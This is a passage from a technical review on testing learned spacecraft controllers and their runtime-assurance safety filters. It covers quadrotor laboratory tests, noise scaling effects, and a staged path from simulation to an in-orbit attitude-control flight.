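The closed-loop tests, which used the measured state, revealed more. The thrust chattered considerably with the spacecraft filter off, so the policy's response to noise caused the chatter in this case. In another test, a conventional controller tried to drive the deputy into the chief. The spacecraft filter held the deputy near the 10 m safety boundary but let it cross slightly. A second filter, which protected the quadrotors from the laboratory walls, also intervened in some flights. Anyone who repeats these tests should log the two filters separately.

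The scaling probably exaggerated the effect of noise. Distances were 65 times larger in the simulation than in the laboratory and time ran 10 times faster, so a velocity error of 0.01 m/s in the laboratory became 0.065 m/s for the simulated spacecraft. The policies had also been trained to act every 10 seconds but acted several times per second of simulated time, which gave them many more chances to react to noise. A closed-loop fuel test should match the noise and decision rate of the real mission.

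### From processor tests to orbit

The quadrotor tests were part of STARS, the Air Force programme on autonomous satellites. In their 2025 account of the programme, Hobbs and colleagues also describe tests on spacecraft processors and on an attitude platform at the Georgia Institute of Technology. On the platform, a person with a joystick acted as the primary controller, and a laser showed where the spacecraft's sensor would point. The filter kept the laser out of a forbidden region.

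These tests measured computing time and whether the filter enforced its constraints, but not fuel or control effort. The programme did report large fuel savings from agents trained with adjustable priorities, but only in simulation. According to its summary, most filter configurations finished in well under 2 milliseconds. The detailed timing results given earlier are less favourable and are the better basis for planning.

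The most recent hardware evidence comes from Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, which appeared in October 2026. The framework moves a controller through increasingly realistic stages:

1. Simulation, first with simple physics and then with a detailed model of the spacecraft.
2. The flight processor, connected to a simulator that responds to its commands.
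3. Real control boards, sensors and actuators, with the spacecraft's motion still simulated.
4. Robots that physically imitate the spacecraft's motion.
5. A test in orbit.

Each stage is closed-loop, so a bad decision affects what the controller faces next. Replaying recorded data through the software would miss this.

The researchers took a learned attitude controller for a small satellite through every stage except the robots. The controller had to point a sensor in a given direction while keeping it at least 45° from the Sun. They ran thousands of simple simulations, ten processor tests and eight hardware tests before the flight. In the processor tests, they found an error in how the software calculated the attitude commands. They also found that the controller was issuing commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres, a kind of fault that wastes control effort.

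In orbit, the controller kept the sensor away from the Sun, but this meant leaving the target direction when the Sun came close. The pointing error and the angle to the Sun closely matched the ground tests. The researchers had rerun those tests after the flight from the satellite's actual starting state, so the match is stronger evidence for their models than for their ability to predict a flight in advance.

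The comparison covers pointing error, angle to the Sun, attitude and rotation rates. It omits control effort, although minimising it was one of the controller's goals. The satellite turned with reaction wheels, which use electricity rather than propellant, so wheel torque or electrical energy would have been a suitable proxy for control effort. Hobbs and colleagues leave the performance of the runtime-assurance filter to future work, so the flight does not show how much a filter worsens task performance or secondary objectives.

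An engineer who wants that figure can run the paired comparison described earlier at each stage and log control effort. If switching the filter off would be dangerous, as it often is in orbit, the comparison has to stop at the hardware stage.

For a spacecraft with thrusters, the hardware stage should include the real valves or an accurate model of them. In the earlier speed-limit example, the ASIF commanded 0.0034 N of braking from a 1 N thruster. An on-off thruster would have to fire for 3.4 milliseconds every second. If its shortest pulse is 20 milliseconds, it can fire only about once every six seconds. The deputy will then repeatedly brake too much and drift back towards the limit, and a policy that speeds up again after each pulse will use fuel that was not included in the simulation. Fuel use calculated from the recorded time each valve stays open includes this effect.
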